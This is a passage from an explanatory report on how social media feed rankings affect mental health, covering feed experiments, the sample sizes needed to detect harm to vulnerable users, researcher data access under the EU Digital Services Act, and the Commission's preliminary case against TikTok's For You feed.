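If b is positive and d is zero, exposure predicts later distress but distress does not predict later exposure. The reverse pattern would suggest that distress affects what the feed shows, and two positive values would suggest that exposure and distress increase each other. Monthly surveys could still mislead if something else caused both. For example, a teenager who starts a diet in October may watch more diet videos that month and feel worse in November because of the diet.

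Random assignment removes that problem. Meta could cap body-focused posts for half of a large group of teenagers, leave the other half with the usual feed, and ask both how they feel about their bodies. If 19% often felt bad with the usual feed, as in Meta's study, it would need about 6,000 teenagers in each group to have a good chance of detecting a fall of two percentage points, a small fraction of the number it questioned in 2021. It would also have to check that the cap had reduced exposure.

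If the capped group felt better, the posts had been doing harm. If it felt no better, distress might have been leading teenagers to see more of the posts, or the posts might have had their effect before the test began, as the feed may have done in the experiment on X users' political views. Meta could check for an earlier effect by also assigning teenagers to a version from the day they joined Instagram.

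## Experiments that re-rank real users' feeds

A platform can change thousands of teenagers' feeds without asking anyone. Outside researchers who want the same kind of evidence have to persuade the company to change the feeds or do it themselves on users' computers, and since 2020 they have done both. Most of these experiments were about politics, but in some, researchers also asked people how they felt.

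### Two ways to change a feed

When a company cooperates, its own software delivers the new ranking on both phones and computers, and its logs record what people saw. Meta cooperated with academics in this way around the 2020 American election. The participants were adults who accepted an invitation at the top of their feeds and could withdraw at any time, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. Princeton SPIA (2023), the public affairs school of one of the lead researchers, reports that Meta could not censor the findings and that the academic lead authors had the final say over research and writing.

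Researchers without a company's help can use a browser extension, a small program that participants add to their web browser. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used one to change people's feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit:

1. The participant opens the site on a computer, and the extension intercepts the batch of posts that the platform sends.
2. The extension forwards the text of these posts to the researchers' server.
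3. Software on the server scores each post, for example for insults or compassion, and then reorders the batch, removes posts or adds new ones.
4. The extension shows the altered batch in place of the original.
5. In the control group, posts take the same route and come back unchanged, so both groups wait equally long for the page to load.

The extension doesn't work in phone apps, and it can reorder only the posts the platform has already chosen. Researchers who want to add other posts have to collect them themselves, as Stray and colleagues did from news outlets, politicians and other public accounts.

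### The algorithm against a chronological feed

The Meta project tested a chronological feed with about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users. For three months, some saw the newest posts first, while the rest kept the usual ranking. The chronological group spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, but less uncivil content on Facebook. The researchers found no significant effect on affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party's supporters than towards the other side's.

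Researchers usually give such effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely people's answers differ. A rise of 0.1 SD would move someone from the 50th percentile to the 54th. According to *New research on social media during the 2020 election, and my predictions*, a post on a statistics blog, the Meta experiments had severe problems detecting effects of 0.02 SD or less, the size its author expected. One of the few significant results was a drop of 0.035 SD in news knowledge, with a margin of error of about 0.027. At that precision, a true effect of 0.02 SD would be significant only about one time in three. The experiment therefore makes a large effect on attitudes unlikely, but it could easily have missed a small one. Its main estimate was also an average over the whole user population, not an effect on any subgroup.

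Chhandak Bagchi, Przemek Grabowicz and colleagues later pointed out that Meta had made 63 emergency "break glass" changes to Facebook's algorithm in early November 2020 to push down untrustworthy sources. They estimated in Courthouse News that these changes cut users' views of misinformation by at least 24%. The control group therefore had an unusually cautious algorithm for part of the experiment. Random assignment still gives a fair comparison of the two feeds people received, but the result may not hold for Facebook's ordinary ranking. Anyone testing a feed's effect on health with a company's help would need a record of every change to the control version.

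*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment that paid X users to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological tab, chosen at random. Because X already offered both tabs, the experiment needed neither the company's help nor an extension to alter the ranking. About 85% of participants said they had mostly or always stayed on their assigned tab. Switching the algorithm on changed political opinions, but switching it off did not. Only 24% of participants had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the result for switching the algorithm on rests on about 1,200 people. Their engagement rose by 0.14 SD, and their policy priorities became more conservative by 0.11 SD. Affective polarisation did not change when the algorithm was switched on or off.

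The asymmetry seems to come partly from the accounts people follow. The algorithm led users to follow more conservative activists, and users who switched it off kept following the accounts they already had. After seven weeks with the algorithm, people's chronological feeds contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than those of the control group. Similarly, if a teenager follows twenty diet accounts because the feed suggested them, a chronological feed would keep showing her their posts, so it would be a poor approximation of what she would have seen without the algorithm. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that the asymmetry could also arise because people who had chosen the chronological feed differed in personality from those who hadn't.

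They also measured well-being and found no significant effect. For people who switched the algorithm on, the estimated effect was a decline of 0.03 SD, and the reported p-value implies a plausible range from a slight improvement to a decline of 0.10 SD. The experiment could therefore have missed a decline almost as large as the political changes it detected.

A split by party suggests that Republicans and Independents account for the political effects, but Gauthier and colleagues write that their sample was too small to test subgroup differences reliably. They describe the smaller sample as a drawback of working independently of X.

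### Engagement against stated preference

Users don't necessarily want a chronological feed either. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, showed 806 Twitter users the first ten posts in their engagement-ranked feed and the ten latest posts from accounts they followed, shuffled together. Users reported how each post made them feel and whether they wanted to see others like it. The experiment measured immediate reactions, since it did not assign people to different feeds for any length of time.

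| | Engagement-ranked posts compared with chronological ones |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 SD |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 SD |
| Anxiety felt by the reader | +0.12 SD |
| Sadness felt by the reader | +0.09 SD |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 SD |
| Wanting to see such posts, all topics | +0.06 SD |
| Wanting to see such posts, political only | −0.18 SD |

Twitter's internal tests had shown that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform. Yet users valued the posts it chose only slightly more than the chronological ones, and for political posts they preferred the chronological ones. This is direct evidence that a ranking can raise engagement without giving people much more of what they say they want, although engagement and stated preference did not conflict for posts in general.

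Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed ranked by stated preference. They scored each post 1 if the user wanted more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user wanted less, and kept the ten highest of about twenty. These posts expressed less anger, sadness and anxiety than the engagement-ranked ones, and users also felt less of all three. The simulated feed was also less hostile, but mostly because it contained fewer attacks on the user's own party. Attacks on the other party were about as common as in the engagement-ranked feed.

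Something similar could happen with health. Ranking by stated preference should help people who are trying to get away from a topic, but it could fail someone with an eating disorder who sincerely says they want diet videos and finds recovery videos irritating. A platform that replaced watch time with survey answers would still have to find out whether its vulnerable users were better off.

Most of the political effects appeared among both left-leaning and right-leaning users, except that the engagement-ranked posts did not significantly improve left-leaning users' view of their own side. Milli and colleagues also report results by demographic group, but Efstratiou and colleagues count 77% of the sample as left-leaning, which leaves only 188 people on the right.

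### Re-ranking by what posts contain

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; final version in *Science*, 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed how much hostile or anti-democratic political content users saw and left the rest of the feed alone. They recruited 1,256 X users whose feeds were at least 5% political. A language model checked each political post for eight signs of partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes, such as support for partisan violence, and flagged posts with at least four.

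The extension left feeds unchanged for three days, then altered the ranking for a week. In one experiment it pushed flagged posts far down the page, so participants saw 91% fewer of them than the control group. In a parallel experiment it added flagged posts taken from other participants' feeds, which raised exposure by 23%.

| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, after the experiment | +2.1 | −2.5 |
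| Anger while using the feed | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness while using the feed | −3.7 | +4.4 |

All these figures are points on a 100-point scale. The two experiments had opposite results, which makes it much harder to attribute the effects to chance or to the extension itself. About 74% of participants said they noticed no impact on their experience of X, so they are unlikely to have adjusted their answers to please the researchers.

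The effects on mood are the most relevant to health. Changing the order of posts made people less angry and sad while they were scrolling, but a survey after the experiment found no significant effect on emotions. Piccardi and colleagues infer that the effects were probably short-lived. The survey was also less sensitive than the measurements taken during scrolling, because people had to recall how often they had felt each emotion and answer on a five-point scale. A one-week experiment cannot show whether repeated bad moods lead to illness.

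Piccardi and colleagues had planned to compare subgroups, found no significant differences and concluded that the effect was consistent across parties. That conclusion is too strong. The warmth result had a standard error (the typical size of its random error) of about 1 point, and the standard error of the difference between two equal halves of the sample would be twice that. The effects in the two halves would have to differ by about 5.6 points for the researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and the overall effect was only 2.1 points.

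Stray and colleagues ran a larger and longer experiment, with 9,386 people over about six months around the 2024 election. They tested five rankings. Two promoted posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one of these also demoted insults and outrage. The others added news or replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes or were likely to appeal to both parties. Across all five, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 SD. Use of Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day, while use of X rose by 0.32, so a less divisive ranking need not reduce engagement.

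The researchers had registered mental health in advance as a main outcome and measured it with the WHO-5, five questions about the past two weeks, such as whether people had felt cheerful or woken up rested. The rankings changed the average score by −0.003 SD, with a standard error of 0.019, which rules out all but a small average effect in either direction. But participants spent only about eight and a half minutes a day on the pages that the extension could change, and the rankings targeted political content. Although the researchers had designed the rankings to do good, participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms (by 0.038 SD), mainly in the groups that received added news or posts that challenged stereotypes. The researchers would have missed this effect if they had measured only polarisation.

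If the new rankings had lowered the well-being of 2% of participants by half a standard deviation, the average would have fallen by 0.01 standard deviations, which is about half the standard error and too small to detect.

Stray and colleagues planned comparisons by party, race and gender, but not by mental health. None of the differences in well-being was significant. There was a larger difference on a quiz about recent news. The average effect was close to zero (−0.024 SD), but the estimate was +0.047 for Democrats and −0.147 for everyone else. Some of this gap may come from the choice of headlines, because the quiz used new ones each time and the published model for survey answers has a single trend over time for everyone. If the later headlines happened to suit Democrats, that could appear in the model as an effect of the feed.

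### Moving the method to mental health

The same design could test the effect of limiting diet videos or posts about self-harm. Piccardi and colleagues' way of recruiting would be especially useful because it would find heavily exposed people without asking for a diagnosis. Researchers could scan volunteers' feeds and enrol those with at least 5% body-focused posts. It would be indefensible to copy the experiment that increased exposure, because showing someone with an eating disorder more of this material might make them worse.

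Re-ranking is harder on phones and for video. Stray and colleagues' server sorted posts by their text and left uncaptioned photos and videos in place. On TikTok, much of the meaning is in the pictures and music, and young people mostly use the phone app. An experiment whose extension improved only the desktop feed could find no effect because participants still saw the original feed on their phones.

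None of the experiments described here set out to study teenagers, and research on young people's feeds often relies on interviews. In *Algorithmic recommendation and adolescent mental health*, 27 British people aged 14 to 19 shared screenshots from TikTok and Instagram. They described feedback loops between their moods and what the apps recommended, and felt they had little control even though they knew roughly how the algorithms worked. *Adolescents' Experiences of Social Media Content Types and Wellbeing*, by Winstone, Parsonage and colleagues, found that the perceived effects depended less on the category of content than on young people's circumstances and how they encountered and interpreted the content. Repeated encounters seemed especially important.

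Such interviews can't establish an effect, but they can help researchers choose what to test. Piccardi and colleagues' extension evaluated each post separately. For harm that builds up, it would be better to count the similar posts a person has already seen that day or week and move further ones down the feed once the count passes a limit. An extension can do this because it already records what appears on the page.

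### How many people a test needs

Suppose researchers want to know whether a new ranking raises the share of users who report harm from 10% to 12%. They want an 80% chance of detecting the rise (the power of the test) and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no effect. The usual formula for the number of people on each feed is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

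Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and 0.84 to the 80% power. With 10% and 12%, this gives

n = 7.84 × (0.0900 + 0.1056) / 0.0004 ≈ 3,800

A university team could recruit about 7,700 participants, since Stray and colleagues had more. But this is enough only if everyone in the study belongs to the group the ranking affects. If the ranking harms only a vulnerable 2% of users, the number needed depends on what the researchers can find out about those users.

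| What the researchers can do | People needed on each feed |
|---|---|
| Find the vulnerable 2% in advance and enrol only them | 3,800 |
| Enrol everyone and identify the 2% afterwards | 190,000 |
| Never identify the 2% | 8.8 million |

The middle figure is 3,800 divided by 0.02. Researchers who identify the vulnerable group afterwards should ask only about illness before the experiment began, because a harmful feed could otherwise change who counts as vulnerable.

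In the last case, averaging across all users hides the harm. If everyone else reports harm at a rate of 10% on both feeds, the overall rate rises only from 10% to 10.04%. The difference is fifty times smaller, and the required sample size grows roughly with the square of that factor. Even a significant result would be ambiguous, because the same rise would appear if the ranking had very slightly increased everyone's risk of harm.

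The existing experiments fall far short of these numbers. If 2% of participants were vulnerable, that would be about 25 people in Piccardi and colleagues' study, 190 in Stray and colleagues' and 460 in the 2020 Facebook experiment. Stray and colleagues contacted over 250,000 people and spent more than $400,000 on recruitment, or about $43 per participant. At that rate, recruiting 380,000 participants would cost around $16 million and mean contacting some ten million people. Stray and colleagues write that their recruitment had "essentially saturated the consumer market research industry for a few weeks". Only 40% of their participants completed the final survey, so a study with the same dropout rate would have to enrol almost a million people to finish with 380,000.

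Outside researchers therefore do better to find vulnerable people first, either by putting one screening question to a large panel or by recruiting through clinics and patients' organisations. They can also measure distress on a scale instead of counting people who report harm. Detecting a change of 0.2 SD takes about 390 people on each feed, and several clinics together might be able to recruit that many. But a small change in a distress score is not equivalent to a case of self-harm. Recruiting through clinics also misses people without a diagnosis, including healthy users worn down by repeated exposure.

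A sample of 380,000 people is ordinary for a large platform. Efstratiou and colleagues cite an experiment in which Twitter put about two million users on a chronological feed, and Instagram surveyed almost 240,000 people in 2021. TikTok's holdout of 15 million would have been large enough even for the last row of the table if the company had asked everyone in it about harm. Platforms can also use viewing histories to identify heavily exposed users before a test starts.

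A company can divide a very large sample into many subgroups, and testing more of them makes false positives more likely. If an analyst checks fifty subgroups and the ranking affects none of them, two or three will still show a significant effect by chance. The company should therefore name the subgroups it will examine before it sees the results, and publish the results for every one.

A company's report that it found no harm to vulnerable users also means little without the size of that group. In a test with 5,000 people on each feed, a vulnerable 2% would be 100 people per feed. The share of them reporting harm would have to rise from 10% on one feed to about 25% on the other for the company to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Outsiders need the group sizes and margins of error to judge such a report, but laws and courts rarely require companies to disclose them.

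## Researchers' access to platform data under EU law

Article 40 of the DSA is one of the few laws that can oblige a platform to give outsiders this kind of information. It gives researchers who study systemic risks in the EU, such as risks to health or to minors, two routes to data. The first covers data that anyone can see on the platform, and the second covers data that only the company can see. The second route opened in October 2025, when the European Commission's delegated act, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), took effect.

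| | Public data, Article 40(12) | Non-public data, Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Independent researchers, with or without an institution | Researchers at a university or other research organisation |
| Who decides | The platform | A national regulator |
| Examples | Posts, comments, numbers of likes | Viewing histories, recommendation data, A/B test results |
| In effect since | 2023 | October 2025 |

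A researcher with public data can count diet videos and their likes but can't tell who saw them or what else was in those people's feeds. An audit of context-dependent harm will therefore usually need vetted access to non-public data. Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, still expects researchers to check first whether public data would be enough, according to its *Vetted Researcher Data Access*.

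### How a request for non-public data works

1. The researchers apply through an EU portal. They prove their affiliation, declare that they are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and promise to publish the results free of charge. They also explain which data they need, for what period, why the project requires it and how they will protect it.
2. The Digital Services Coordinator, a national regulator, of the country where the platform has its EU base has 80 working days to decide, though it can extend this if it gives reasons. Researchers may file with their own country's coordinator, which passes the application on.
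3. If the coordinator approves, the applicants become "vetted researchers" and the platform receives a "reasoned request". This sets out the data, the dates and the form of access, and the coordinator publishes a summary.
4. The platform provides the data, along with documentation such as codebooks, or asks the coordinator to amend the request.

Ireland's regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, makes most of these decisions. It said it was responsible for 15 of the 25 services that the EU had designated as very large (Coimisiún na Meán, 2025).

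A platform can object that it does not have the data, or that sharing it would seriously endanger its security or confidential information. It has to substantiate the objection, and commercial interests do not automatically justify a refusal, though they may justify stricter safeguards. If the coordinator rejects the objection, the platform can propose mediation at its own expense, but the coordinator may decline. The mediation deadlines add 65 working days to the first 80, for a total of 29 weeks, not counting the time the coordinator needs to rule on the objection or any court case.

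The coordinator also decides how the researchers will work with the data. For sensitive records, it can require a secure processing environment, a computer system where researchers can analyze the raw data but not take it away. The operator, which may be the platform or a third party, must log who uses the system and provide enough computing power. A third party seems preferable because a platform that ran the system would keep the logs of what its own auditors do.

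The European Commission's examples of data that researchers can request include individual histories of exposure and engagement, the data used to personalise recommendations, records of changes to moderation systems, and the "testing of new features prior to their deployment". TikTok's 2022 holdout would not fit that last description well, because TikTok had already given the change to 90% of its American users (and none of the users in the reported test were European). But these are only examples, so a researcher could still request the records of a holdout that continued in Europe after a launch. Researchers cannot use Article 40 to make a company collect new data, for example by asking its holdout group how they felt.

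Researchers also have to guess what data a company holds. Platforms must publish catalogues of their data, but Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS considers these underdeveloped and superficial, according to Bruns's notes on her September 2026 lecture (*Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act in Search Engine*, 2026). The DSA does not define "data", and Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that platforms exploit this by narrowing the word to predefined, aggregated and anonymised datasets. An aggregated dataset might give the average share of diet videos in 15-year-olds' feeds, but it would hide the few teenagers who saw hundreds.

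### No approvals in the first year

The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, mostly for data from social media platforms. It highlights illegal content, advertising transparency and AI features as topics. It describes the applications as under assessment, although the Irish regulator had already refused at least one. According to Bruns's account of the lecture, no coordinator had approved any application by mid-September. No study published by then could have used data obtained this way, so the evidence on feeds still comes from test accounts, browser extensions, users' own records and released or leaked company data.

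The refused application is the best-documented one. In *If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026), two members of a Dutch team describe their team's request for TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. The team applied on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened, and learned on 19 February 2026 that it had failed five of the seven criteria. The Irish regulator did not accept the team's proof of affiliation because the documents were not in one of the regulator's official languages. It also found too little information on the team's independence from commercial interests, its data security, its reasons for the data and time frames requested, and how it would publish results without exposing personal data.

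All the members worked at universities, and two had taken part in a pilot project on this procedure. Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame their own preparation. They filed before much of the official guidance came out, and treated the application like a research grant proposal rather than a legal procedure under Irish administrative law. They now advise applicants to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. Such involvement is reasonable for sensitive data, but it favours large universities. A team that wanted the viewing records of teenagers with eating disorders would face the same difficulties and also have to justify using health data.

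Goanta and Iamnitchi also warn that, even after approval, the contract will probably bar researchers from sharing the data outside their team, so other scientists will find it hard to check the results. If an audit found serious harm, the company would be one of the few parties able to rerun the analysis, and it would have a strong interest in the result.

### The cases against X, TikTok and Meta

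The Commission's enforcement on researcher access has so far concerned public data. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for breaking the DSA's transparency rules, including €40 million for obstructing researchers. Marsh and Seiling (2026), in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, analysed the decision after a committee of the US House of Representatives published it. For five months after the duty began, X had no process for assessing applications and granted none. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7% of applications. It told the Commission that three employees handled the requests part-time. It steered rejected applicants towards paid access and gave successful ones the equivalent of a package it sold for $5,000 a month or more.

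The Commission rejected three arguments made by X: that research must concern EU risks "directly and exclusively", that X could reject researchers outside the EU on data protection grounds, and that studying how people misuse a platform is different from studying its design. It also decided that X may not use its terms of service to stop eligible researchers from scraping (automatically collecting) public data from its site. This helps outside auditors, but it may not cover the test accounts used on TikTok, because a feed that TikTok assembles for one account is not obviously public.

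X has since promised free access, faster screening and new terms on scraping. The Commission accepted this plan on 16 July 2026 and gave X six months to carry it out, with an external audit to follow, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). The Board for Digital Services, which advises the Commission, had considered the plan insufficient, mainly because of weaknesses in the audit. The Commission clarified several points in response, but nobody will know whether access has improved until 2027.

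In October 2025 the Commission reached preliminary findings against TikTok and Meta. According to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*, the Commission suspected that the companies' procedures and tools made access burdensome and left researchers with partial or unreliable data. TikTok replied that loosening its safeguards would put the DSA in conflict with data protection law, and asked regulators how to reconcile the two. Meta denied any breach and said its tools met the DSA's requirements.

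Neither finding seems to have led to a final decision. Digital Policy Alert's timeline of the TikTok case, *European Commission investigation into TikTok's compliance with Digital Services Act's obligation*, still showed the October findings as the latest step in June 2026. On 30 November 2026 the Commission made commitments by Meta legally binding, but they concern reporting illegal content and appealing against moderation, not research. A Commission spokesperson said platforms had not offered strong enough commitments in other investigations, according to The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026).

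### Which data answer which question

Even full access to a platform's data would not be enough for every audit, because platforms do not hold all the evidence.

| Data | Audit it makes possible | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Content labels | How much material on a theme there is, and whether the company's tools recognise it | Platform; researchers can label public posts themselves |
| Exposure logs | What each user saw, how much of it and in what order | Platform; users can request their own |
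| Ranking scores | Which predicted behaviour moved a post up the feed | Platform |
| Experiment records | What a change in the ranking did to anything the company measured | Platform |
| User surveys | How people say they feel, and whether they wanted what they saw | Platform, or researchers who run their own |
| Health records | Whether users have a diagnosis or have needed treatment | Doctors, hospitals and insurers |

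Answering most questions about context-dependent harm requires at least two kinds of data. For example, researchers need both exposure logs and diagnoses to find out whether diet videos are more common in the feeds of people with eating disorders.

One useful study would not require health data. If TikTok had kept some European users on an older version of its feed without the newest limits on repetition, a vetted researcher could request exposure logs for those users and for users with the limits, then compare extreme exposure in the two groups. TikTok could have made the same comparison with its 2022 holdout.

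Article 40 applies only to platforms and search engines, so researchers would have to approach hospitals separately to measure illness. Patients could agree to let a hospital and TikTok each send their records to a secure environment run by a third party, with names replaced by matching codes. TikTok would learn who was taking part, so the study should also enrol people without a diagnosis so that taking part would not reveal that someone was ill.

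### When users donate their own records

With data donation, researchers don't have to go through the coordinator or rely on the company's cooperation. EU data protection law entitles users to request a copy of their personal data, which they can then give to researchers. TikTok's file lists the videos a user has watched, with times and links. Researchers can remove private messages from the file before it leaves the user's device. They can also ask donors about their health, and so link exposure to an outcome in the same person. Griffiths and colleagues needed only 91 participants to compare the feeds of people with and without eating disorders, because they knew who was ill.

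The files contain no ranking scores and do not show which other posts the system considered. Links stop working when the platform or the creator deletes a video. The most harmful videos are probably the most likely to disappear, so researchers should download the videos they need soon after receiving a file.

A more serious weakness is selection bias, which arises because people who donate differ from those who don't. Suppose 10% of teenagers have a mostly sad feed. If 5% of them donate their data and only 2% of other teenagers do, perhaps because worried users are more interested in the study, the share with a sad feed among the donors will be

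(0.10 × 5%) / (0.10 × 5% + 0.90 × 2%) ≈ 22%

This is more than twice the true figure. If teenagers with sad feeds are ashamed of them and only 1% donate, the share drops to about 5%. Researchers can correct for having too many girls or too few 13-year-olds, because they know how common these groups are in the population, but not for shame they haven't measured. Comparisons between donors can mislead too. If unhappy teenagers donate mainly when they blame their feed, unhappy teenagers with ordinary feeds will be missing, and the link between sad videos and distress will look too strong.

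Teenagers may also need a parent's permission, which could exclude those who hide what they watch. EU data protection law does not cover the dead, so bereaved parents generally cannot use it to obtain a child's viewing record, although individual countries can make their own rules.

Vetted access would solve much of the selection problem, because a platform can draw a random sample that includes people who would never volunteer. Researchers could also compare donors' feeds with the random sample to see how unusual the donors were, and check the company's data against the donated files. That check seems worth doing, because *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) reports that TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything.

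### Who should know that a user is ill?

An auditor who studies harm to people with eating disorders has to know who has one. A company that wants to protect these people has to know or infer this about all its users. EU data protection law prohibits the use of health data unless a specific exception applies, such as explicit consent. The EU's highest court ruled in 2022 that data that indirectly reveal a sensitive fact get the same protection. If a company infers from watch time that a user has anorexia, the inference would therefore probably count as health data, even if it is wrong.

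Under the delegated act, researchers can rely on the exceptions for scientific research or substantial public interest to process health data, provided they assess the risks to the people concerned. The platform's legal duty to share the data gives it a legal basis for the transfer. Researchers need only the platform's exposure logs, so they can do their work without giving it any diagnoses. But these rules cover research, and a company that wants to infer illness to change people's feeds needs a separate legal basis. Explicit consent would be the obvious one, but people who do not accept that they are ill are unlikely to give it.

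RankAid, the proposal to re-rank feeds by estimated vulnerability, depends on such an inference. In a simplified version of the idea, the system subtracts a penalty from each post's score:

adjusted score = S − v × r

Here v is the user's estimated vulnerability, from 0 to 1, and r is the risk of the post. In the first section, a diet video scored 2.54 for user B and a cooking clip scored 1.2. If the diet video has a risk of 2 and the cooking clip has none, the cooking clip ranks higher once v exceeds 0.67. At an estimate of 0.8, the diet video's score drops to 0.94, but at 0.3 it is still 1.94, so it stays on top. B's protection therefore depends on how well the system estimates B's vulnerability.

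RankAid was tested on film ratings. Such a test can show whether the method reorders a list as intended and how closely the new list still matches people's tastes, but not whether software can recognise suicidal users on a video platform or whether those users would feel better with the new order.

Vulnerable users will be hard to recognise because they are rare, which leads to many false alarms, as it does when labelling videos on a rare theme. If 2% of users are vulnerable, and a classifier detects 80% of them but wrongly flags 5% of everyone else, about three quarters of its warnings are wrong. These mistakes do little damage if a warning only moves some diet videos down the feed. They would matter much more if the company alerted parents or the police, or if the list of flagged users leaked.

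A company could also misuse a correct guess. As Solarova and colleagues point out, the DSA forbids targeting advertisements at users of any age by profiling them with sensitive data, but this ban does not cover ordinary recommendations. Data protection law should prevent a company from using an estimate of someone's vulnerability to keep them watching, but without access to the ranking data, an outsider could hardly check whether the company complies.

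Age raises a milder form of the same problem, because a reliable check may require collecting identity documents or face scans from everyone. Solarova and colleagues note that the EU's data protection authorities have warned companies not to use age-check data to profile minors beyond what is strictly necessary.

When harm builds up over many videos, a company can avoid much of this by limiting how many everyone sees, for example to 20 diet videos a week, instead of diagnosing people. The athlete from the first section would lose some useful tips, and the limit would need an exception for recovery videos, but the company wouldn't need a list of ill people. The limit doesn't protect someone whom the first video can harm. For that person the company has to guess or ask, and asking seems better. Turning on a setting that blocks diet videos reveals less than disclosing a diagnosis, and the user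 doesn't have to explain why. However, the setting will miss people whose illness makes them want the videos.

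## The EU case against TikTok's For You feed

The European Commission supervises the largest platforms under the DSA and can demand their internal documents and run its own tests, while researchers have to apply for data. On 6 November 2026 it announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's For You feed breaks the law by leading users into "rabbit holes", long runs of similar videos that may harm their mental health. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that officials said this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged the engagement-based recommender of a major social media platform, and that they knew of no similar enforcement action anywhere else.

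### The duties and the penalty

The Commission relies on two articles of the DSA, and a third provides for outside checks:

- Article 34 requires a platform to assess diligently, at least once a year, the systemic risks that its design creates. These include actual or foreseeable harm to minors, public health and mental well-being. The platform has to consider how its recommender influences them.
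- Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the specific risks the platform has identified. The platform must also consider how these measures affect fundamental rights.
- Article 37 requires a yearly audit by an independent firm, at the platform's expense.

The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover. Neither TikTok nor its parent company, ByteDance, publishes its global revenue. *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026), an analysis by the German digital rights group Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, puts the maximum at about €10 billion if the Commission counts all of ByteDance's turnover. Fines can be much lower than the maximum, as the one against X was.

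Because the law covers foreseeable harm, the Commission only has to show that TikTok assessed the risk badly or did too little about it. Unlike a bereaved family suing for damages, it does not have to prove that the feed made anyone ill.

### What the Commission found

The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* alleges a loop between watching and ranking, in which the more a user interacts with a type of content, the more the feed "recommends similar content". This can be harmful when the content concerns sadness, isolation or body image, especially for minors and vulnerable adults. Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026) quotes a longer press release that criticises TikTok's system for treating repeated watching or liking of weight-loss videos as a positive sign of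 interest. Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie adds that a like may not be a request for more, since some people like or share a video because they think its subject deserves attention.

Investigators chose to study videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, which one official called the "least harmful" category. Officials gave "what I eat in a day" videos and the "SkinnyTok" trend as examples. Harm is harder to demonstrate this way because no single video looks bad, but TikTok also cannot answer the charge by promising to delete more videos. Even if TikTok had removed every rule-breaking video from Chase Nasca's feed, about 5,500 sad or troubled ones would have remained.

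The Commission obtained internal documents and data from TikTok, examined some 20,000 videos, and brought in psychologists, psychiatrists and specialists in system design. An official Martin quotes said it did not need the exact algorithm. That is reasonable, because the charge concerns how the feed responds to behaviour, which test accounts can show without the code. The clinicians could judge whether a sequence of videos might plausibly make an eating disorder worse but could not measure whether it had, so the published evidence concerns exposure and expert opinion about risk.

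A sample of 20,000 videos is also smaller than it sounds. At Nasca's rate of 540 a day, one person would see that many in 37 days. If the videos came from 40 accounts, and those from the same account were as similar as in the earlier example of effective sample size (ρ = 0.05), they would carry about as much information as 770 independent videos. With 400 accounts, they would carry as much as about 5,800. The Commission hasn't published the number of accounts or said whether all 20,000 videos came from test accounts.

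The Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had noticed some of these risks in its own assessments but had not analysed them properly, and that the measures it took were ineffective. The Commission's objections to the three main measures agree fairly well with earlier evidence and allegations.

| TikTok's measure | The Commission's objection | What others have found or alleged |
|---|---|---|
| Dispersion | Does not sufficiently reduce how often the feed recommends similar content | Amnesty's French test accounts still received long runs of sad videos in 2025 |
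| Refreshing the feed | Helps only briefly | New York alleges that the change is temporary |
| "Not interested" | Stops working after a while, because viewing time counts for more | In 5 of 15 runs by Kaplan and colleagues, a topic returned once the account watched it again |

The last row does not show how the Commission's finding differs from the result of a preliminary test by Kaplan and colleagues. In that test, when accounts tapped the button every time, the topic fell almost to its level in an untrained feed. The two results are compatible if the Commission's accounts at some point stopped tapping but kept watching. If they tapped every time and the topic still came back, the button has become less effective or works less well for body image than for cooking.

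### The changes it wants

The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users say they prefer, stop basing recommendations on viewing time, make the controls easier to find and use, and test the algorithm regularly.

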